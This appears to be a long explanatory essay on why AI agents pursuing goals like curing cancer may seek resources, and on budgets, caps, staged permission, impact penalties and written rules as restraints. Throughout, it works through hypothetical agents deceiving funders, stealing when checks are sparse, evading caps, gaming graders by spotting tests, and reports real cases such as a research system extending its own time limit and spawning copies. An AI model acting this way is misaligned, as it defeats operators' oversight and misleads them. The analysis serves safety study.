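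Suppose, in the drug-testing example, that a cure is worth 1 to the agent and that each test costs it 0.005. Before any results are in, its score for a plan of n tests is

1 − 0.95^n − 0.005n,

where 0.95^n is the chance that all n tests fail. The 45th test adds 0.0052 to the chance of a cure, slightly more than it costs. The 46th would add just under 0.0050, so the agent stops at 45. Other costs give other stopping points.

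| Cost of each test | Tests in the best plan | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77 | 98% |
| 0.005 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 32 | 81% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 40% |
| More than 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

An agent with such a penalty in its goal no longer has a use for unlimited resources. But its $1 billion pays for only ten tests, so with a penalty of 0.005 per test it still has a reason to raise money for 35 more. To remove that reason, the designers would have to set the penalty at about 0.03, and the right figure depends on how promising the candidates are. If better patient data doubled each test's chance of success to 10 per cent, an agent with a penalty of 0.03 would have reason to run 12 tests.

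The calculation assumes that the agent commits to all the tests at the start. If it runs them one at a time, the cost may not stop it. After 45 failures, the next test still has a 5 per cent chance of success, which is worth ten times the test's cost, so the agent carries on until it finds a cure. It would need 20 tests on average, but about one search in ten would go past 45. In practice, a long run of failures would suggest that researchers had misunderstood the disease, and the agent would stop once it thought the next test had less than a 0.5 per cent chance of working.

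The cost also has to apply to more than the agent's own spending, or the agent can avoid it by getting other people to run tests for free. An agent that pays for 45 tests scores about 0.68. If it could persuade a group of universities to run 100 tests at their own expense, it would score 0.99. The difference equals the cost of 63 tests, so the agent has a strong reason to persuade the universities, and the same reason to deceive them if honest persuasion fails.

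If every test counted against the agent, no matter who ran it, this gap would close, but the agent would then gain by stopping other people's trials once there were enough. The designers would do better to count only the tests the agent causes, which requires a way to work out what it has caused and records it can't alter.

A cap on tests does not change the agent's goal. With a cap of ten tests, the agent has a 40 per cent chance of finding a cure, and an eleventh test would add 3 percentage points. The agent therefore has a reason to get the cap raised or to evade it. It might produce good results, exaggerate them, or open a second bank account. A low cap limits the harm an obedient agent can do, but it also makes evasion more rewarding. Under a cap of 45 tests, one more would add only 0.5 percentage points, and under a cap of 100, only 0.03.

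A cap works only if it covers every route to the resource and the people who can raise it are hard to mislead. Taylor and colleagues note that a system might get around a limit on its own hardware by running part of its computation on other computers. If designers could remove the incentive to do that, they might be able to tune a system's abilities until it did its job well enough and no better.

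One way to remove the incentive would be to make the agent indifferent to the cap. In 2010, Armstrong suggested a method for agents whose goals the operators may want to change. The designers add a correction to the agent's score that cancels whatever it would gain or lose from the change. In the example, raising the cap from ten tests to 20 would lift the chance of a cure from 0.40 to 0.64, so the correction would subtract 0.24. Taylor and colleagues think existing designs of this kind "leave much to be desired", but hope that a better one might also cover the agent's computing resources. However, the correction would not apply if the agent used a second bank account, because the operators would not have raised the cap.

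The effect of an instruction to stay within a limit depends on what the agent learned in training. Suppose it learned to treat any breach of the limit as a fixed loss of 0.10. Running 13 tests instead of ten would add 8.5 percentage points to its chance of a cure, which is too little to justify the breach, but running 14 would add 11 points, which is enough. A fixed loss prevents only small breaches, because it is the same for larger ones and so gives the agent no reason to stop at 14.

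The agent might instead have learned to rule out every plan with more than ten tests, whatever it would gain. This rule is closer to what people mean by respecting a budget, and it removes the incentive to raise money for an eleventh test. The rule would also have to cover the purpose of the limit, or the agent could ask a friendly laboratory to run the extra test under the laboratory's name. Or the agent might have learned to avoid only the breaches its trainers would notice, since those were the breaches they penalised. All of these agents might run exactly ten tests while somebody was checking.

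### Permission in stages

Operators seldom know in advance how much freedom an agent can handle, so they may start with very little and add more as it proves reliable. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes topical acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. The system reviews a questionnaire and photos of the patient's face, and can prescribe only from a preapproved list. ABC News described the three stages in which its freedom grows in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

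| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case after the system has issued the prescription |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

Accounts of the last stage differ. ABC News reports a sample of 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews. To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

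This is a reasonable test of competence. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If its true rate is 96 per cent, and each of the first 100 patients counts once, it has about a 79 per cent chance of reaching the 95 per cent target. A system that agreed with physicians only 90 per cent of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance.

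The test reveals much less about motives. That hardly matters for Nolla's system, which matches faces to treatments and probably has no plans for its own future. But the people running it hope to expand its use. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would like to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. An agent looking for a cure would have similar reasons to want to reach the next stage, because more authority would let it run more tests. Stages don't remove that incentive, but they give the agent an honest way to act on it.

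Suppose a research agent starts with $1 billion and its operators check every payment it makes. If it behaves well, they give it a second billion and check only one payment in ten. At either stage, it could steal another $1 billion with a single false payment, but if the operators found out, they would end the search for a cure. In the first stage they would certainly find out, so the agent does honest work whether or not it has any scruples.

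In the later stage the agent has $2 billion, and by Carlsmith's comparison the theft is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 82 per cent. If one payment in ten is reviewed, that chance is 90 per cent, so an agent that cares only about the cure steals. It behaved well in the first stage because of the checking.

With the same figures, if the operators checked one payment in five, the theft would succeed only 80 per cent of the time and the agent would stay honest. Random checks are much better at catching repeated misconduct than a single act. With a 10 per cent sample, the operators have a 52 per cent chance of seeing at least one of seven false payments, and a 90 per cent chance with 22. The greatest risk is an agent that needs to cheat only once, so it would be safer to keep requiring advance approval permanently for large and irreversible steps, such as dosing the first patient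 in a trial.

Critics of Utah's programme worry about the same loss of supervision. In May, before the acne pilot began, the campaign group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) of designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". By then, the state was running a pilot that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* counts that pilot's staged review, in which physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, as a meaningful safeguard.

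Staged permission also depends on what the supervisors can find out. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patients treated and outcomes observed, so part of the evidence comes from the company under review. An agent that wrote its own reports could make itself look reliable without breaking any spending limit. It could also improve its rate of agreement by sending every difficult case to a physician. That might be good medicine, but supervisors would learn little about how the agent handled difficult cases alone.

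### Charging for changes to the world

A cost on each test covers only what the designers thought to charge for. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty for all large effects at once, so that nobody would have to list the harmful ones. The agent's score becomes

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ (mu) sets how much the changes count. The task score u needs an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. If it had none, as with "cure as many people as possible", the agent could accept any penalty in return for enough success.

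To measure R, the agent compares the world it expects if it carries out its plan with the world it would expect if it had never been switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein make the second world a real possibility by sending the signal that switches the agent on through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Everything the agent does will move some atoms, so the comparison needs to ignore trivial differences. One proposal describes each possible world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R is then the largest change that the agent's existence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The facts don't need to matter to anyone. They are included because an agent that set out to cover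 the Earth with laboratories would almost certainly disturb some of them, so the penalty would discourage it from starting.

Another proposal treats an agent as low-impact if an observer with a lot of data about the future would struggle to tell whether the agent had ever run. Both versions count only effects that the agent can predict. If the agent makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a close election, it is not penalized for this important effect because it could not have foreseen it.

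This example, with invented numbers, shows how such a penalty could discourage the agent from gathering resources. Suppose the agent can do nothing, run its ten funded tests, or seize a second billion dollars and run 20 tests. Running the funded tests has an R of 0.02, and the seizure has an R of 0.30. With μ at 1, the funded tests score 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 and the seizure scores 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34, so the agent stays within its budget. It chooses the funded tests for any μ between 0.86 and 20. It seizes the money if μ is lower and does nothing if μ is higher.

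Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that anyone could find the right value of μ safely. The obvious method is to start with a very high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent begins to do something useful. But the useful range might be so narrow that, after a million harmless reductions, the next one skips it and makes the agent dangerous.

### When the cure counts as a side effect

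A cure for cancer would prevent close to ten million deaths a year, with large effects on families, hospitals and pension funds. Those effects are the reason for wanting a cure, but a general measure of impact counts them along with the harm. In the example, suppose a cure adds 10 to R. The honest plan has a 40 per cent chance of finding one, so its expected addition is 4, compared with 6.4 for the seizure.

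| What counts as impact | Agent seizes the money | Agent runs the ten tests | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests and the seizure | μ below 0.86 | μ from 0.86 to 20 | μ above 20 |
| Those, and the effects of a cure | μ below 0.090 | μ from 0.090 to 0.0995 | μ above 0.0995 |

The highest safe value of μ used to be about 23 times the lowest, and is now about 11 per cent above it. Designers who lowered μ in steps of 20 per cent could miss the safe range.

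Taylor and colleagues see a worse problem. An agent told to build a house for its operator while changing as little as possible could get a better score by building the house and then keeping the operator out. They expect the problem to be particularly serious for large goals "such as curing cancer". An agent whose task is to find a cure could find one and then make sure that no patient received it. This plan would be as likely to succeed as one that let patients have the cure, but it would have a smaller R, so the agent would prefer it at every value of μ above zero.

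Researchers call it offsetting when an agent completes its task and then cancels the effects of its success. Measuring success by the number of patients free of cancer would not prevent this. The agent could cure the patients and then cause enough deaths to return the death rate to what it would have been without the agent.

The penalty can even create a new reason to interfere with people. Anyone who notices the agent at work may talk about it or change their plans, and those reactions add to its impact. Taylor and colleagues imagine an agent that uses all its resources to stop bystanders from noticing it, as discreetly as it can.

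Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated part of the difficulty and suggested that the penalty exempt the result people want. In the simplest version, the penalty ignores the content of the agent's message, such as the formula for a drug. The agent then has no reason to hide the formula, but nothing ensures that the formula is safe, so people would have to test it as carefully as any other.

They also describe a cleverer version that uses stock tips, and it carries over to medicine. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works. The agent picks a compound, or a random device picks one if the agent is off. After the trials, somebody announces whether the chosen compound cured patients. The penalty compares only worlds in which the announcement is favourable, so it compares a cure the agent found with a cure found by luck. Both worlds contain the cure and all its good effects, so those effects don't add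 to the penalty and the agent gains nothing by suppressing them. The penalty still applies if the agent seizes laboratories, because nobody seizes them in the world where the cure was found by luck.

This works only if luck had a reasonable chance of success. A chance of one in 1,000 may be enough, but if a cure needs an entirely new kind of medicine, there might be no case of finding it by luck to compare with. A quantilizer has a similar weakness, since it rarely chooses anything that ordinary researchers almost never do.

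Taylor and colleagues suggested a penalty that exempts changes caused by achieving the goal, such as patients living longer, and counts all others. This would wrongly exempt liver damage from the new drug, which the cure also causes, and penalize buying test tubes, which it does not cause. They would therefore have the agent ask its operators about doubtful effects, which makes the penalty depend partly on human approval again.

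Later researchers changed what the penalty compares the agent's actions with. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues simulated an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the penalty measured differences from a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed the problem. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as an impact. By the same reasoning, an agent that had published a cure would incur a penalty for suppressing it.

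The remedy may leave an agent with no reason to clean up after itself, because it always compares actions with doing nothing. Suppose the agent's new drug turns out to damage patients' kidneys. The damage will continue if the agent does nothing, so warning the patients would count as a change. Designers can reduce this problem by penalizing the agent in advance for the delayed effects of each action, as far as it can predict them.

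Before his theorem about power, Turner worked with colleagues on a penalty that targets power more directly. It lowers the agent's score when an action changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Seizing a laboratory would help with many of those goals, so it would incur a large penalty. Publishing a cure changes patients' lives but hardly changes what the agent itself can do, so most of the good effects go unpenalized. This approach handles the medical case better than penalizing every change in the world, and it worked in small simulations. Armstrong then pointed out that the agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent to gather power, while its own abilities stayed much the same.

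Large numbers of agents pose a further problem. A thousand research agents might each take a share of laboratory time too small to matter, but together leave none for anyone else. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could deal with this case, but see it as a warning about the method. People who repair an idea one fault at a time will stop when they can't think of another, and the idea may still be unsafe.

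### Rules that come before the task

Impact penalties are still mostly a research proposal. AI companies rely more on the third kind of budget, an instruction that the agent has learned to respect. Some have also written general rules for what should happen when a limit gets in the way of a task.

One example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which the company published in September as a draft for public consultation. It covers the models that Microsoft builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft describes controlling superintelligence as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

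Microsoft's draft rules for its AI models bar them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. According to a September report in THE Journal, the draft also places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under these rules, an agent limited to ten tests would have to report after the tenth failure that it had not found a cure, even if it knew how to pay for an eleventh.

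A ranking of this kind differs from a penalty because no gain can outweigh breaking a limit. If an agent loses 0.10 for breaking a limit, a large enough gain will outweigh the loss. If staying within the limit always comes first, a plan with a 40 per cent chance of a cure beats a forbidden one with a 99 per cent chance. The agent then has no incentive to steal money.

The wording of a rule still matters. An agent whose first priority was to make a breach as unlikely as possible would be a maximiser again, with obedience as its goal. It might spend its whole budget on auditing its contractors, or refuse to start any trial in case somebody overspent. A rule works better if it limits what the agent itself knowingly does, because the agent can always comply by declining to act.

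The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses this approach for a short list of absolute prohibitions, which restrict Claude's own actions without requiring it to prevent breaches by others. One forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. For less extreme cases, Anthropic asks Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, to use the power it has with restraint, and to turn down power it should not have. Claude should generally place support for human oversight above its other values, but weigh its priorities together rather than apply them as a strict ranking. When it meets an ordinary obstacle, such as a refused permission, Claude may report that it cannot do the task as specified, which Anthropic greatly prefers to getting round a safeguard.

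A rule against taking resources without authorisation suits an agent searching for a cure. A rule against taking more than the task needs would hardly restrain it, because it could truthfully say that another billion dollars would improve its chances. It is usually easier to check whether the operators approved the money than whether the agent needs it. But the agent can still mislead them to get approval, so a rule about resources also needs a rule about honesty. Microsoft's ban on hidden reasoning would help, since operators who can read an agent's reasons for requesting money are harder to fool.

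Written rules restrain an agent only as far as training makes it follow them. Microsoft published its draft code of conduct before using it in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the document is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Models from several companies have worked around limits during tests, so a developer can't assume that a model will respect a budget just because a written rule sets one.

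## Would an AI that understands the request still behave this way?

Critics most often reply that the disaster stories depend on a machine that takes "cure cancer" literally. Nobody who asks for a cure wants the AI to give everyone tumours, as it does in Russell's story, and today's language models can interpret the request correctly. If they also act on that interpretation, people don't need to write a perfect goal or list every forbidden shortcut.

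### A machine that takes people literally

Pinker made this objection when language models were still primitive. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what a sentence means. Pinker counts interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence, so in his view a robot that hears "grab the waiter" and lifts the head waiter over its head is not very intelligent.

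Language models have largely proved Pinker right about interpretation. But in the same extract he argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses this point against the idea that clever machines will want to dominate us, though it also weakens his other objection. If motives are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand exactly what we meant and have no motive to do it.

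Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to "eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently". Thorstad had given it a different goal, so it had not taken his words literally. He concludes that we can't assume future systems will need their goals written as crude formulas.

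The conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Thorstad described the atrocity himself, so the model only had to condemn it, whereas an agent planning research would have to notice the harm in its own plans. Refusing also did not hold up any research, because none was under way. Russell's book came out in 2019, so the model may have learned from texts that explain what is wrong with the tumour story.

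Thorstad's test of GPT-4o was a single conversation, which is a tiny sample. A model that agreed to give people tumours half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of passing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model agrees less than once in 1,000 conversations, a tester would need about 3,000 refusals in a row. Thorstad also says that GPT-4o is far from the best model. Newer models understand requests better, but they also carry out much longer tasks, so his result may be weak evidence about them.

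### Goals written in plain language

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) gives a more detailed version of the objection. In older systems, developers had to express a goal as a mathematical reward, and the system learned to do whatever earned it. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it.

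Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world full of keys, it kept collecting them instead of just opening the chests. Training that rewards a goal also rewards the usual means to it, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that agents trained this way could come to want power for its own sake.

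"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" argues that language agents largely avoid both problems, misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading its neighbours to vote for it. An agent that reads "put the red brick on the blue one" can use common sense to see that flipping the red brick over doesn't count. Operators can also read the agent's plans, and a weaker model can check each plan for danger.

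Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this argument to Carlsmith's 2021 estimates. Each probability in the table is conditional on developers building human-level general AI and on the earlier steps happening.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With a large reduction | With a modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
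| People permanently lose control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language agents lower two of the probabilities "very substantially" and one "moderately". The reductions in the table are illustrations, showing two ways of turning those words into numbers. The result is 0.05 or 1.9 per cent depending entirely on which is used.

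They also assume that the underlying model doesn't know its answers are controlling an agent, and so would have no reason to answer misleadingly. That is no longer true of most AI agents, because developers tell the model what tools it has and what its job is. Companies also now train language models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so a crude score may have shaped the model even when its operators give it a plain English request such as "find a cure for Parkinson's disease".

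### Understanding a limit and being moved by it

Soares answered the objection in 2015. Humans enjoy sex because that enjoyment led their ancestors to reproduce, but people who learn this don't adopt reproduction as their goal or conclude that contraception is wrong. Similarly, a system could understand that its designers wanted a cure without theft or kidnapping, and still not care about avoiding either. Soares concludes that designers must build a system to pursue their intentions as well as understand them, but he does not say that this is impossible.

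Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, contrasts evolution with AI training. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, from human writing. Later training can build on these concepts, making a model more likely to come to care about honesty itself. It doesn't guarantee this, because a model can also use its knowledge of honesty to predict which lies people will notice.

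Training could produce a model that understands a limit and discounts it if breaking the limit earns more reward. Suppose a model practises on drug searches with a fixed budget. It succeeds 40 per cent of the time if it stays within the budget and 64 per cent if it overspends. The graders give one point for success, but none if they notice overspending. If they notice a fraction d of cases, overspending earns on average

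0.64 × (1 − d),

which is more than 0.40 when d is below 0.375. Training then makes overspending more common, even though the instructions forbid it.

Better checking helps, but the model may learn where the checks are. Suppose graders always notice overspending in half the tasks and never in the other half. A model that always obeys the spending limit earns 0.40 on average, and one that always overspends earns 0.32. A model that obeys only in the half where graders notice earns 0.52, and it has to understand the limit very well to do this.

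In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company he runs, in which this kind of training went wrong. Researchers told a Claude model not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude "decided it must be a 'bad person'" and began behaving destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the company understand its training environments. Cheating then no longer conflicted with the model's idea of itself as good. The experiment used environments from Anthropic's real training, so the problem can arise outside a laboratory exercise.

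It is hard to tell from outside whether a model cares about a limit or only understands it. Asking the model doesn't help, because either kind can explain the limit well. Testers learn more by giving it a chance to gain something by breaking the limit. Suppose a model that cares about its budget exceeds it in 1 per cent of such tests, and a model that only understands its budget does so in 60 per cent. Ten tests without a breach are then about 8,600 times as likely if the model cares. If the model that doesn't care has a 50 per cent chance of recognising each test, and keeps to its budget whenever it does, the ratio falls to 32. If it recognises every test, the results barely help testers tell the two models apart.

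Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A model that cared about its limits would behave about the same whether or not it believed it was being evaluated, so comparing the two cases is more informative than observing good behaviour in an obvious test.

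Researchers can also look inside the model for the cause of its behaviour. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a part that will soon fail. Anthropic can identify tens of millions of internal patterns that correspond to concepts people understand, and it checks new models for signs of deception and power-seeking before releasing them. If a pattern linked to getting caught were active whenever the model reasoned about its budget, and the model overspent when researchers suppressed that pattern, they would have good reason to think it had kept to the budget mainly to avoid getting caught.

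Testers could also gradually increase how much breaking the limit improves the model's chance of success. If the model stays within the limit when overspending would add two percentage points, but overspends when it would add 20, it gives the limit a little weight. An agent close to finding a cure would have more to gain from overspending than it did in most of its training.

### Many motives, some of them borrowed

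Amodei objects mainly that the usual argument treats AI models as "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks models learn a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so that it doesn't have to derive every method from the goal. A model that had learned to act like a careful clinical researcher would ask volunteers for consent because careful researchers do, without calculating whether consent would speed up the cure.

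This is a serious objection to treating a real model as if it cared only about a cure. An agent that also disliked theft enough would not steal a second billion dollars, even if it were certain to get away with it.

Readers of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, disagreed about whether Amodei was attacking a straw man. The argument for instrumental convergence doesn't always require an AI to have a single goal, since Yudkowsky and Soares rely on just one of its many preferences being open-ended. Carlsmith thinks they assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the system, so any benefit would justify it.

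Amodei still thinks the danger is real. He expects some of the strange behaviour that emerges from training to be persistent and destructive, whatever its cause, and to matter more as models become more capable. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* takes a similar position in its title. A model could also seek power because it has learned to play a power-hungry character, without working out that power would help with its task. Instrumental convergence would not explain that behaviour, and a narrower task might not prevent it.

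Other critics say that the fear of ambitious machines comes from human storytelling. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) begins with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television, in which GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and got help by claiming to have poor eyesight. The essay compares his account with the researchers' transcripts and calls it "wildly misleading". It argues that such stories reveal more about us than about language models.

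Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, suggests that these stories are based on human intelligence, which evolved through competition and is therefore bound up with wanting to dominate rivals and collect resources. A designed machine need not have those desires. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly argues that a well-designed system need not want to survive, because its goals depend on what people tell it to do. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry itself for spreading the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

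These critics are right that a misreported experiment is poor evidence and that words like "ambition" can mislead. But the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines having human desires. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. To answer the argument, critics have to show that the robot has other motives or that its makers can control its goals, and people's enjoyment of stories about robots isn't evidence for either.

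Science fiction may also be one of the causes of the danger. Amodei notes that models learn from many stories in which AI systems rebel, and this could shape how they expect to behave.

### Raising money with good intentions

A model can easily learn to refuse to give people tumours, because almost everyone condemns it and the act is obviously wrong from its description. Applying for a grant and urging the FDA to approve a promising drug sooner both sound respectable, and many conscientious people have done them. A model that imitated these people would therefore also seek money and influence, and it could not tell from a description of these acts when it had gone too far.

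An agent with good values would have some reasons to stop. When another test would add almost nothing to the chance of a cure, an agent that also cared about malaria patients would probably spend the money on them and leave laboratory time for malaria trials.

An agent that cares about every patient has more uses for resources than one that cares about a single disease. Once Parkinson's research has enough money, the agent can still use more for malaria, and then for tuberculosis. It also has a stronger reason to hurry, because people die while it waits for permission. Even a system with perfect long-term values would have a reason to take power, though it might use that power well. Carlsmith observes that the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as strongly to such a system.

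Caring about patients rules out cruel methods, but may shift an agent's incentive to gather resources towards methods that look kind. For example, the agent might exaggerate a drug's early results to attract donations, believing that the donations will save lives. It will have less incentive to gather resources overall only if it also cares about how it gets them and who has the right to decide.

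The right conduct for an agent is probably more limited than for a human researcher.

| What would help | What a conscientious researcher might do | What an agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Apply for grants and approach donors | Draft honest applications for its operators to approve and send |
| Laboratories | Book time, with some to spare | Book what the approved plan needs and release what it doesn't use |
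| Patient data | Ask a hospital for access | Ask through its operators and use the records only for the agreed purpose |
| Faster approval | Campaign for a change in the rules | Give its operators the evidence on both sides, and contact officials only if authorised, saying that it is an AI |

A researcher who campaigns for faster approval is one person, with colleagues and an employer who can object. An agent might run thousands of copies, each writing to a different official. Its operators also can't yet reliably tell whether it means well. If 999 agents in 1,000 do, letting them all raise money without asking also lets the one that doesn't. Making them ask first slows down the 999, and patients could die if the delay is long, but it gives people a chance to stop the other one.

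An agent that never mentioned a shortage of money would also fail its patients. An agent should tell its operators how much the chance of a cure would improve with more money, say how sure it is of that estimate, and accept the answer if they refuse. Even so, a very persuasive agent might get almost anything it asked for without lying. The operators could ask it to include the best case against each request, and could get a second opinion from someone who has not spoken to it.

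### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

Amodei wants to give Claude the character of a good person. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that current training methods will instead produce a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards. Their prediction is alarming if safety requires motives very like ours. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, thinks safety may not require such motives.

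Carlsmith accepts that small errors would be disastrous in a system that reshapes the whole future according to its own values, because searching very hard for the best possible outcome tends to find places where those values differ from ours. But an agent that follows instructions mainly needs to recognise and reject dangerous actions. He compares this to recognising cats in photographs. A program can do so reliably with a slightly odd concept of a cat, but the oddness would probably matter much more if the program searched for the most cat-like image possible.

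Suppose an agent has learned a strange idea of "authorised spending", in which an approval counts only if it is in writing. It might annoy its operators by ignoring approvals they gave by phone, but it would still refuse to steal from a hospital. Carlsmith makes the same point with "schmonesty", an invented concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An agent that cares about schmonesty is safe if the two also agree in the dangerous situations it meets.

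He thinks such motives should apply to the agent's actions and not to their results. An honest agent of this kind checks whether its next action is a lie, and it refuses to lie to a regulator today even if it expects that refusing will lead it to tell five lies next year. An agent trying to minimise the total number of lies might lie now to prevent those five, or seize control of the regulator to stop people from lying.

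Carlsmith sees two main difficulties. The first is that an agent that strongly wants a cure may find a harmful method its scruples don't cover. For example, an agent that won't lie to the FDA might pay a patient group to repeat true but misleadingly selected facts. The second is how much weight the scruples should have. The agent sets them aside when a cure seems close if they have too little weight, but it may refuse useful work over a tiny risk of breaking one if they are absolute. Carlsmith therefore thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, whereas Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task.

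Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how well good behaviour in training will carry over to real opportunities to take power. A research agent, for example, might train for years without a real chance to take over a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to reduce this difference by testing a model thoroughly at its full ability before giving it any dangerous opportunities, then continuing to review a random sample of its real work. He points out that current models already behave fairly well in many situations they did not meet in training.

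*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes the opposite approach and starts from the social and moral drives people are born with. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows what code would produce good motives of this kind. Even if someone knew, a human-like conscience would not settle how much money or influence an agent should seek, since people with ordinary consciences disagree about that.

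Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives can be strange but safe, yet he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives to stop AI systems smarter than us from seeking power. He hopes that less capable systems, which people can still check and restrain, will help to find a better method first.

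## What have AI agents done when their tasks ran into limits?

AI agents have often worked around limits on their time, access or authority that kept them from finishing a task. The evidence comes from research software, controlled tests, and incidents in which agents broke into real organisations' computers. Nearly all of it concerns programming, mathematics or computer security, so it bears only indirectly on an agent looking for a cure.

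### A research system short of time

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, which used language models to do machine-learning research. The system came up with ideas, wrote and ran experiments, and drafted papers about the results. Lu and colleagues set a time limit for the experiments. When some ran over, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster (*The AI Scientist*, 2024).

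A longer limit would have helped the system finish, just as a higher cap on tests would help the agent in the drug-testing example. But the AI Scientist also used extra resources to no purpose. In one run it kept starting new copies of itself until somebody stopped it, and in another it saved nearly a terabyte of files. These look like programming mistakes, but anyone who measured only how much the system used would have mistaken them for resource gathering.

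The AI Scientist could waste little except computer time. A laboratory agent that treated limits in the same way might run an experiment nobody had approved. Researchers could test this by giving such an agent a budget that is slightly too small and recording whether it reports the shortage, asks for more money or overspends.

### Goals in controlled tests

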